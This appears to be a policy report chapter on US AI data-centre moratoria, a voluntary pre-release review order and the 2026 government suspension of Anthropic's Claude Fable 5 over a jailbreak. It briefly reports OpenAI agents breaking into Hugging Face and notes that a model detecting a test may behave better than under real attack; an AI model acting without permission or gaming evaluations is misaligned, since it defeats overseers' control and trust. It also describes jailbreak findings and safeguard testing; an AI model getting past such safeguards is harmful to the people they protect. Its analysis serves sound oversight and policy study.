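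Congress has done little with the bill. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) shows that the Senate version went to the Commerce Committee in March and the House version to two committees in June, with no further action listed. The Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium on buildup* (2026) reports that in mid-November a group of current and incoming House Democrats was still urging Congress to pass it. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs.

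They will have more allies then. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on one of the House committees that received the bill, endorsed a national moratorium in June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). But the Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate on a bill and 67 to override a veto, and President Trump wants more data centres. The new Democrats also disagree among themselves, the law firm Mayer Brown warns in *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026).

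Some lawmakers prefer a narrower approach than a moratorium. Saxena (2026) reports in *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress* that Representative Greg Landsman plans a single large bill that would make data centres pay for their own power and disclose their water use, and would ban secrecy agreements with officials. Companies could keep building under those rules.

### What states and localities did

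States and towns have moved faster. By March 2026, Sanders's office had counted more than 100 communities with moratoria and 12 states considering one. According to Jacobin, Maine nearly became the first state to adopt one, but the governor vetoed the bill, LD 307, after both chambers of the legislature had passed it.

New York went first instead, in July, when Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a halt to new hyperscale data centres, the very large kind that cloud and AI companies use. She said progress should not bring higher utility bills, depleted water supplies or noise (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). The state legislature had passed a stricter moratorium that technology companies strongly opposed. WXXI News reported in November that Hochul had until the end of the year to sign or veto it (*NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required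 AI accuracy warnings*, 2026). On 2 December many upstate residents and environmental campaigners were still pressing her to sign (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*).

Texas may matter more to AI companies because so many of them want to build there. Its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, paused grid approvals for data centres of 75 megawatts or more in August and halted environmental permits in September. In an opinion piece against moratoria, *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing’s Biggest Gift*, Lacalle (2026) estimates that the pause put almost 20% of planned US data centre capacity at risk of delay.

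A project at risk of delay may still be built. A pause in approvals does not by itself stop a site that already has approval. The 75-megawatt threshold is nearly four times the federal bill's, so a developer could also try to stay under it by building several smaller sites. A company that generates its own electricity may not need the grid, although it would probably need an environmental permit. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised to replace the pause with a formal moratorium.

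In New Mexico, lawmakers are drafting a moratorium of perhaps 18 months, and Governor-elect Deb Haaland has promised to order a pause on her first day in office. The chair of the state House's appropriations committee, who had earlier backed a huge data centre project for Oracle and OpenAI, is among those who changed position. Constituents' worries about electricity prices and water persuaded him, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). Voters in 13 states decided at least 50 local ballot measures on data centres in November, and Mayer Brown reports that majorities favoured tighter limits in nearly all of them.

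These moratoria had little to do with dangerous AI. The reported reasons for the halts in New York and New Mexico are bills, water and noise, and the Texas pause works through the electricity grid and permits. Purser says land use and electricity also drove Denver's moratorium, although Sanders cited it in support of his own proposal. Jacobin describes the state campaigns as a response to energy demand, carbon emissions and job losses, of which only job losses come from what AI does.

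The federal bill is the clear exception. Its findings quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, and the 2023 letter calling for a pause in training. The emphasis changes with the audience, however. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) keeps the Senate bill's reference to "the future of humanity", but its press release, the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), refers instead to long-term economic and social stability.

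A moratorium meant to protect water and electricity customers can succeed even if AI companies train the same models elsewhere. New York's order did nothing about misaligned agents, so it should be judged by whether it achieves that purpose, not as an AI safety measure.

### How much a halt would slow frontier models

A ban on building new data centres leaves existing ones running, and their electricity use can still grow considerably. Ireland's grid operator has accepted very few new data centre connections around Dublin since about 2021. Yet data centres' share of the country's metered electricity rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, according to official statistics, as centres that already had connections used more of their capacity.

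A halt also takes time to have an effect. Lacalle says a 100-megawatt data centre takes about 24 months to complete in the United States. A one-year ban on new projects would therefore mostly remove capacity that was due to open around two years later. The federal bill would have an effect sooner because it would also stop work on half-finished sites.

Meanwhile, companies can reallocate the chips they already have, since the same chips can often train new models or answer users' questions. Suppose a developer uses 10% of its chips for its largest training run and the rest for customers and experiments. Raising that share to 40% would give the run four times as much computing power without any new chips. If training compute normally grows fivefold a year, this would replace about ten months of growth. The developer couldn't keep raising the share for long, and it would have to serve fewer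 customers or run fewer experiments. But a company that expected a more capable model to bring in far more money might accept the loss.

Better methods are another source of progress. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, while algorithmic efficiency has improved about threefold a year. Together, these imply that *effective compute*, the amount of compute needed to get the same results with unchanged methods, grows about 15-fold in one year and 225-fold in two.

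Suppose that training compute stays fixed for two years while efficiency keeps improving threefold a year. Effective compute then grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold, which is 25 times less than without the freeze. But the two-year freeze would delay progress by only about 14 months, because a ninefold gain takes about 10 months at the normal pace.

| Assumption over two years | Growth in effective compute | Equivalent normal progress | Delay |
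|---|---|---|---|
| No freeze | 225-fold | 24 months | None |
| Hardware frozen, efficiency still grows threefold a year | 9-fold | 10 months | 14 months |
| The same, but companies also quadruple the share of chips used for training | 36-fold | 16 months | 8 months |
| Hardware frozen, efficiency growth falls to twofold a year | 4-fold | 6 months | 18 months |

The ninefold figure is much less certain than the arithmetic suggests. Researchers discover better methods partly by training many trial models, and they have had more chips for this every year. If the supply stopped growing, they might test fewer ideas, or test them only on models too small to show whether they work at the frontier. Some methods also help much more in large training runs than in small ones, so part of the measured gain in efficiency may depend on growth in compute. On the other hand, a shortage of chips could speed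 up the search for better methods by giving companies a stronger reason to economise. AI systems that do research might also speed it up, although they need chips too.

A company that moves chips from experiments to one large training run gets a bigger model now but may find fewer improvements in methods for the next one. The 36-fold case assumes that the company avoids this, for example by taking chips from serving customers instead.

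All these cases assume a freeze on every frontier developer. The state measures fall far short of that. The federal bill would come closer, particularly if it banned chip upgrades, but the delay would still depend on how much construction moved abroad.

### Relocation

Companies can move training more easily than many other uses of a data centre. People notice when a chatbot answers slowly, and some customers need their data to stay in the country. A training run has no users waiting for it, so companies can do it wherever they find enough chips and electricity.

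Singapore is the usual example of data centre construction relocating. Its government paused new data centres from 2019 to 2022 because of their energy and land use. Construction continued elsewhere in the region, and Purser notes that Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud division have together committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. In 2024 Microsoft announced investments of $2.2 billion in Malaysia and $1.7 billion in Indonesia, Google announced $2 billion for Malaysia, and Amazon said it planned to invest $6.2 billion in Malaysia by 2038.

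These figures show that the regional industry kept growing, but not how much of it the pause pushed out of Singapore. They cover promises rather than working capacity, and companies made most of those promises after the pause had ended. Malaysia also has cheaper land and power across a narrow strait, so some companies would have gone there anyway. Singapore still kept its existing data centres, and in 2023 it began admitting selected new ones that met efficiency standards.

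The comparison with Singapore fits the United States even less well. Singapore is a small city-state that stopped a small part of a regional industry. Lacalle reports that 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 is in the United States, and other countries could not quickly find the power and buildings to replace future American growth. They are trying to, however, and Purser cites a projection that data centre capacity in the Middle East will rise from 1 to 3.3 gigawatts in five years.

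Relocation within the United States would be much easier. A company refused in New York can try Ohio and use the same engineers and suppliers. Purser expects moratoria in Democratic states to push data centres into conservative places with looser rules. The Texas pause complicates her prediction, but as long as some states welcome data centres, a state moratorium will mostly affect where companies build. A national halt would prevent them from moving to another state.

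The federal bill's export ban is also meant to keep data centre construction from moving abroad. Singapore could not control the chips that went to its neighbours. But the ban would be hard to enforce, to judge by the much narrower restrictions on chips for China. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a data centre company based in Singapore, for suspected smuggling. The department did not blacklist it until November 2026. That month it also issued a rule to close another loophole, which let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres outside China. Sanders's bill would require similar vigilance in most of the world.

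Most of the leading chips are made in Taiwan, and some never enter the United States. The bill also covers re-export (shipment from one foreign country to another), but its reach would depend on how far US jurisdiction extends over foreign-made chips. Even if the bill were perfectly enforced, factories could keep making chips unless governments also limited production, and unsold chips could add to an overhang.

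Lacalle worries more about China. He argues that the rate at which a country adds compute matters more than how much it already has, and that a moratorium would add a political obstacle on top of America's power shortage. By his figures, China has received about 10% of the AI compute added since 2022, a seventh of the American share. He also cites Chinese officials, who report that the country's AI computing capacity grew 146% in a year. If that pace continued while the United States added nothing, the American lead would shrink from roughly seven to one to about three to one in a year, and would disappear in a little more than two years.

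The two sets of figures measure different things, and China may not be able to keep up that pace because, as Lacalle acknowledges, its main constraint is access to advanced chips, which US export controls restrict. Still, the calculation suggests that the length of a halt matters a great deal. The United States could probably halt construction briefly without losing its lead, but the bill has no end date, and Lacalle has good reason to doubt that Congress would soon agree on all its conditions.

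### Whether a pause can stand in for policy

Purser calls the moratorium a double-bank shot because Congress would regulate buildings to limit compute, and limit compute to slow AI. She would rather Congress regulated AI directly, for example by funding an AI safety institute with the authority to require evaluations of frontier models, or by protecting employees who report dangers. She also wants better unemployment insurance for workers who lose their jobs.

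Purser objects that a pause is no substitute for governance. She is right, but the sponsors do not really propose it as one. They want Congress to create federal approval of AI products before the halt ends, which is close to the mandatory evaluations she supports. They disagree mainly over how to get there. Purser thinks tying AI safety to electricity rates and union jobs makes Congress less likely to deal with any of them, and the politics of 2026 gives her some support. The House voted 417 to 3 in September for a bill asking state regulators to consider making data centres pay for grid upgrades. Senate Democrats blocked even that modest measure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). A bill with eight difficult conditions would face many more opponents.

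The socialist magazine Jacobin also objects to the moratorium, calling it a strategic blunder that would probably increase the concentration of wealth it is supposed to prevent. One way this could happen is that companies that already own large data centres could charge more for computing time, because newcomers could not build their own. The bill's conditions on sharing wealth would apply only to the laws that end the halt, so incumbents might benefit for years before then. The magazine prefers democratic oversight of AI. A moratorium doesn't rule that out, but it is harder to tell whether it would make oversight more likely.

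Koopman and Frazier, of the Abundance Institute, reject outright the idea of buying time. In *The problem with pausing data centers*, they argue that computing is the foundation of AI, so pausing data centres means pausing AI and letting whoever controls permits ration progress. They also argue that people learn to govern a technology by using it. They point out that three years after the 2023 letter asked for a six-month pause, the catastrophe its supporters feared had not arrived.

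They wrote that the problems with AI came from familiar human failures, "not systems escaping human control", but within months OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Three years without a catastrophe was in any case weak evidence about later, more capable systems. Their argument about learning through use is better, but it applies less to a halt on data centre construction than to a ban on AI products, because people could still use and study existing models during the halt.

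Koopman and Frazier also disagree with Purser about whether a halt to building would stop AI. They think it would, while she thinks its effect would be too small. The rough figures above suggest an outcome between the two, with a complete two-year freeze delaying AI by several months to a year and a half, and an incomplete one delaying it by less.

### The case for starting with buildings

The best argument for the moratorium is that a building that uses as much electricity as a small town is hard to hide. An inspector can find it from its grid connection or cooling equipment, whereas a new training method may exist only in a few researchers' files. A government that wants some control over AI development could sensibly begin with large data centres.

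The bill makes poor use of this advantage. It lets the Energy Department inspect sites and demand documents, and it requires quarterly public reports on every AI data centre. The reports must cover water, energy, emissions, noise, cooling chemicals, wages and several other subjects, but they need not include how many AI chips a site contains or whether anyone is using them to train a frontier model. Regulators could estimate the number of chips from the energy figures, but they would learn little about the training. Adding those two items would help control AI more than most of the others on the list.

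Defenders can also argue that a moratorium would give Congress a reason to legislate. AI companies gain from a deadlock in Congress while building continues. Under a moratorium, they would need a new law before they could expand, so they would have a reason to bargain over its terms. This is a serious answer to Purser's question about what Congress would do with the time. However, companies might lobby only for repeal, and the deadlock that now prevents regulation could then prevent an orderly end to the moratorium.

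New Mexico is an early test of how the bargaining might go. Its lawmakers are drafting the moratorium together with the rules that would follow it, which is more promising than pausing first and deciding on rules later. But Micaela Lara Cadena, one of the legislators who first proposed a pause, fears that some recent supporters have joined to weaken those rules. The planned safeguards include making data centres cover their own energy costs, but none reported so far deals with the safety of AI models.

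Supporters value the coalition behind the bill as much as the bill itself. Common Dreams' *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*, which also calls for a ban on superintelligence, reports that more than 500 organisations have joined the call for a national moratorium. It cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 85% of Democrats, 76% of independents and 55% of Republicans opposed new data centres in their communities. In the same poll, 79% of voters put safety ahead of innovation in AI. One reader replied to Purser that a bill like this takes people's worries about the environment or their jobs seriously, and so can introduce them to the wider risks of AI.

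Purser worries that a campaign led by progressives could turn AI safety into a cause of the left. The poll and Abbott's pause in Texas both suggest that opposition to data centres is less partisan than that. The coalition may be weak for a different reason, because many of its members could get what they want without any change to frontier AI. A company that paid for its own power plant, used little water and built far from any town would remove most of the complaints that led people to vote, and it could still train any model it liked there.

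## Government review before release in the United States and the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Testing before release examines an AI model directly, while a halt on data centres affects models only through the buildings that run them. President Trump set up a voluntary testing scheme on 2 June 2026. Ten days later, his administration used a different legal power to restrict Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had been available for three days. The restriction had no formal connection with the scheme, but it probably made the scheme look less voluntary to AI companies.

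### Executive Order 14409

The government was already testing frontier models before the order. Anthropic and OpenAI gave early access to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency in the Commerce Department. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Officials went further because new models could find and exploit serious software flaws by themselves. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that Trump abandoned a draft in May that allowed 90 days for review, and that the version he signed allows 30.

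The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes a review that would work as follows:

1. Officials build a classified benchmark that measures a model's skill in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model".
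2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets that definition.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. A partner might be a company that runs a power grid and wants to find weaknesses in its own systems.

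Only the first step is compulsory, and it binds officials, not companies. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work, while NIST has a consulting role. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) notes that an intelligence agency, not a civilian body, makes the final decision on the threshold. Breaking Defense (2026) adds that nobody can opt out of the NSA's oversight. That claim is plausible for a model already on sale, because the NSA can test any product it can buy, but the order gives the agency no power to demand an unreleased one.

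The order sets a threshold for which models the government examines, but none for which models are safe enough to release, and it attaches no consequence to a bad result. It also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous mainly because it could help someone make a pathogen might never qualify for examination.

White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called the order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry", according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. The Congressional Research Service's briefing for Congress, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is more cautious. It says major developers could decline to take part, the definition could be too narrow, and the review could be too short to find the risks. It adds that federal systems holding sensitive details of the most powerful models would be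 an attractive target for hackers.

Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. This is weaker than a ban on licensing, because another clause leaves intact whatever powers officials already have under other laws. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer whose review took too long or whose secrets leaked would have to sue under another law.

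### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the details. On 3 August the White House said they had met the deadline, but would not reveal what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). Officials went through it with companies the next day. They planned to give the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, asked which models it covered. The White House has apparently not released it since.

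There are good reasons to keep some of the framework secret. A developer who knew the test questions could train a model to do badly on them and so avoid review, and an attacker might learn which capabilities worry the NSA most. But these reasons do not apply to the length of the review, the names of the deciding officials or the way to contest a mistake. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) complains that the public will not learn which companies the framework covers or who the trusted partners are. Hale (2026) reports that federal agencies had been sued over the framework by early September.

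Conner also asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Anthropic let the UK's AI Security Institute test Mythos 5, but the institute did not get the next version, Mythos 5.1, before release. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* does not establish why. If the American framework is the reason, a scheme meant to improve testing has kept one of the most experienced testers from examining a model before release.

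The US government has also published less of its own testing. In June officials told NIST's testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The unit has since added "superintelligence" to its name. By November it still had no permanent director, and officials had asked it to report informally to a White House office (Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*). Some critics fear politicians will soften its findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

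### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model in June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it for defensive security work.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The government orders Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, and Anthropic shuts off both models for everyone |
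| 26 June | The Commerce Department lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the restrictions |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The order of 12 June was an export control, which limits what foreigners may obtain. It covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it blocked Americans too. Nationality was also a poor guide to danger, since an American criminal could have kept access under the order.

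The dispute was over a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Jailbreaks can be universal, unlocking a wide range of forbidden tasks, or narrow, unlocking only a few. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a jailbreak for Fable 5, and their warnings prompted the order, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Anthropic later confirmed that the government had acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

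Amazon stood to lose from a suspension because it has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sells Claude to its own cloud customers, but it also builds competing models. Whatever its motives, security researchers are supposed to report flaws. Amazon later helped Anthropic and the government review the evidence.

The administration's case is known mostly from secondhand accounts. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that officials heard that Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model. The Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable the model. The administration said the report had come from a "highly credible trusted partner". On this account, officials had received a serious warning about an unusually capable model, and Anthropic would not withdraw it while they investigated.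 Waiting might have given attackers time to find the same method.

Anthropic gave a different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day. The company said that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. It also said that it had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic obeyed the order but argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new frontier releases.

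Anthropic then tested whether Fable 5 had revealed anything that people could not get elsewhere. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit code. If the tests were fair, this is strong evidence that the bypass added little danger. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong interest in that result, and CNAS still described the severity as contested on 26 June.

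### What changed before access returned

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous requests. It stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and found both versions extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified withdrawing the model from all users.

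Anthropic also promised the government that it would give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in his letter of 26 June that the talks had made "significant progress", according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. An unnamed source close to the administration had earlier told Axios that the solution might simply be an "attitude fix", in a passage quoted by the programmer Willison.

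The government never published a condition for lifting the restrictions, so nobody outside the talks can tell how much the decision to lift them depended on the classifier and how much on Anthropic's promises. One anonymous remark doesn't prove that personal relations decided the matter. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a fragile truce.

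### What testing could not show

Anthropic's staff, the US government, the UK institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before release. CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that the UK institute built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Anthropic says no tester found a universal jailbreak, and both statements can be true if the UK institute's jailbreak was narrower. Either way, readers of the documentation already knew that people could bypass the safeguards.

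No amount of testing could have ruled out another bypass. If each independent attempt has a chance *p* of success, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* failures and no successes, testers can therefore be about 95% confident that *p* is below 3/*n*.

In January 2026 Anthropic reported that 198,000 attempts against an earlier version of its defences had produced no universal jailbreak. The true success rate could therefore be as high as about 1 in 66,000. At that rate, a million further attempts could produce about 15 successes, and Anthropic says Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people.

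The situation is worse than this calculation suggests, because attackers learn from their failures and share what works. The UK institute developed a more powerful attack method in February, and in April it found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. The January tests could provide little evidence about methods that nobody had invented yet. A model that detects a test may also behave better than it would with a real attacker.

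Testing can still show how hard a bypass is to find and how much damage it could do. Anthropic has begun to draft a scale for measuring this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and CNAS has proposed its own.

| Question about a jailbreak | Anthropic's term | CNAS's term |
|---|---|---|
| How much does it add to what people can already do? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of task does it unlock? | Breadth | Universality |
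| How easily can other people obtain it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| How much work does it take to turn it into an attack? | Ease of weaponization | – |
| Does it work only in one exchange, or also in long tasks? | – | Depth |

If Anthropic's tests were sound, the Fable bypass would score low on the first question, and Anthropic says the bypass was also narrow. It might score higher on the third question, because CNAS reports that researchers at several companies had found a bypass. Neither proposal specifies a score at which a government should intervene.

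### A decision without a published procedure

The alleged governance failure would remain even if Anthropic were wrong about the jailbreak. No public standard set out how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government acted, and no published procedure required anyone to reproduce the result first. The letter did not tell Anthropic what it had to fix. The framework under the June order did not exist yet, and even if it had, it would not have helped much because it deals with models before release.

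Anthropic also had little prospect of an independent appeal, because the main US export-control law exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from most ordinary judicial review. If the department used its usual powers, the company could have appealed to a senior official in the same department or gone to court with a narrower argument, such as that the order violated the Constitution, but neither route would have been quick.

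The need to act fast is the best defence of what the government did, but other regulators act fast and still face review. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, can suspend an airline's certificate immediately in an emergency. The airline can then appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate body that must decide within 60 days.

CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to run a standing process for jailbreaks. They would receive reports, reproduce each attack, and try it on other companies' models. They would then choose a response that fits the danger, from a patch to identity checks on users to cutting off public access. In June the administration went almost straight to cutting off access. A team ready to compare models might have confirmed or refuted Anthropic's claims within days, which suggests that the lack of a procedure also weakened the technical evidence.

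### Voluntary review as licensing in practice

Conner's title refers to a "de facto" licensing system. The argument is that companies may formally refuse review but cannot realistically do so. Mondaq's analysis cites the risk of national security scrutiny and reputational damage. After 12 June, companies had a more concrete reason to cooperate because they had seen the government shut down a rival's main product within hours. Although the process was formally voluntary, Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

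The administration can answer that section 3(c) should be read literally, and that nobody has shown that the administration refused a release under the framework. One suspension under another law is weak evidence of a licensing system. But if the critics are right, developers face informal pressure that works like a licensing requirement, without the published criteria, written reasons and right of appeal that normally come with a formal licence.

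OpenAI gave some users access to GPT-5.6 before others. A staged release fits the order well, since the government's 30 days end when trusted partners receive a model, and the public release can come later. It also limits the damage if a problem is found late, because withdrawing a model from a few dozen organisations is much easier than withdrawing it from everyone. But while the framework remains secret, outsiders cannot tell how freely a company chose such a schedule.

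Compulsory pre-release review would almost certainly need an act of Congress. The president can direct federal agencies, but he cannot impose a general duty on private companies without a legal basis. Existing export controls provide a partial basis, but they are a clumsy substitute for a safety law because they regulate who may receive a technology, not how safe it is. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes their use against Fable 5 as an escalation.

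Even a statute could be challenged under the First Amendment. American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission before publication, and a developer might argue that publishing a model's weights is protected speech. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that licensing rules for exporting encryption code were unconstitutional, but it later withdrew the decision and the government relaxed the rules. Courts have not settled how far such arguments apply to AI models. A law with clear criteria, short deadlines and prompt review by a judge would have a better chance of surviving than one that left decisions entirely to officials' discretion.

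The Congressional Research Service lists one bill in Congress that would require evaluation of certain AI models before deployment, although that bill is mainly about discrimination. The Service also lists a draft that covers security testing of frontier models.

### Why companies ask for compulsory testing

Even on the day of the suspension, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In its post of 30 June, it asked for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers, partly so that people who defend computer systems can rely on access to powerful models. It also promised to help with a "voluntary" industry standard, a smaller commitment. Amodei's proposals of November went further and would also let regulators block training runs.

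OpenAI has also argued for compulsory testing, and by August it was asking policymakers to give the government's testing centre more money and support. The quality of compulsory tests depends on the people who run them, so if Congress required testing without strengthening the centre, the result would be long delays or superficial checks.

A company could reasonably want testing before release to be mandatory because its rivals would then have to wait for testers too. A less flattering explanation is that large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, so they benefit from stricter rules.

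Critics make a similar complaint about the voluntary framework. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) writes that large companies saw it in August, while developers of open-source models were mostly left out. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) reports a warning that the government may be deciding who gets a head start. A company that knows the threshold can plan its release around it, and one chosen as a trusted partner can use a new model before its competitors.

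Leaving open-source developers out of the review also makes little sense for safety. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off because it controlled, or could cut off, the computers the model ran on. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy, so testing is useful only before release.

Favouritism is a weaker explanation for the Fable case, since the company that suffered was one of the largest. But suspicion of favouritism is still a reason to publish the rules. A published, compulsory test that applied only above a high level of capability would exempt most small firms and at least let the rest find out what they had to do.

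### The White House accord of September

The administration chose another voluntary measure instead. On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on what he calls "super intelligence". It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

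On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on a timetable (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). By the end of the year, each company should have an internal team and an external auditor monitoring model safety, and should announce how it will check that its models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and by the same date the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

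The accord's new controls address models acting without permission, which was the problem at Hugging Face. The June order left out this danger, and its benchmark measures what a model could do in a cyberattack. The new controls could also apply during development, when the Hugging Face attack happened.

It gives outsiders much less power, because the companies hire the auditors and none of the steps announced in December makes a release wait for an audit. Businesses also pay the firms that audit their accounts, but the law requires public companies to publish audited accounts and punishes fraud. Without comparable rules, a bad report on a model might never reach anyone beyond the company's board. Unlike China, which makes developers file certain AI services with a regulator before launch, the United States still depends on companies' consent unless it uses a power such as export controls.

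### Extraordinary intervention or resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists behind AI as Normal Technology, set out before the Fable case when a government should need an unusually good reason to intervene. They give three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

- It is precautionary, which means that it restricts something because of harm people expect and not harm that has occurred. It is more extraordinary if a less restrictive remedy was available.
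- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the maker of a tool that criminals might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal processes of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

They argue that the more of these marks a measure has, the stronger its justification must be. They place voluntary pre-release testing fairly low on the scale and think it could help by giving defenders time to prepare.

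They mainly object that stricter controls would only briefly delay the spread of dangerous capabilities. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have been very expensive, but they had some success because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. In their view, AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and rivals can match a frontier model within months. A government determined to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading would have to control more and more, perhaps including open models and the movement of researchers.

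They would rather invest in making society more resilient to misuse, which in cybersecurity includes finding and patching flaws before attackers use them. They admit that governments have been reluctant to fund resilience, partly because restrictions on a few AI companies are easier to justify than measures that affect all of society.

The journalist Derek Thompson shares much of Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI's economic effects but disagrees with them about the risks. In their summary, he argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because it can develop dangerous abilities that even its developers did not expect. Cyber and biological risks could therefore appear quickly in many fields, and he thinks this "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations" to keep products that are too dangerous off the market. Narayanan and Kapoor object that he does not say exactly which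 restrictions he means.

The Fable suspension has the first two marks and most of the third. Anthropic knew of no harm from the jailbreak, and a better classifier was a milder remedy, although it took time to build. The restriction fell on Anthropic and its users, who had not attacked anyone. The administration's authority came from an export-control law passed by Congress, but it used the law in a new way and gave no public reasons. By this test the suspension needed a very strong justification, and there is none in the public evidence. Anthropic's comparison also supports the point about short delays, because anyone who wanted the same results could have kept using Kimi K2.7.

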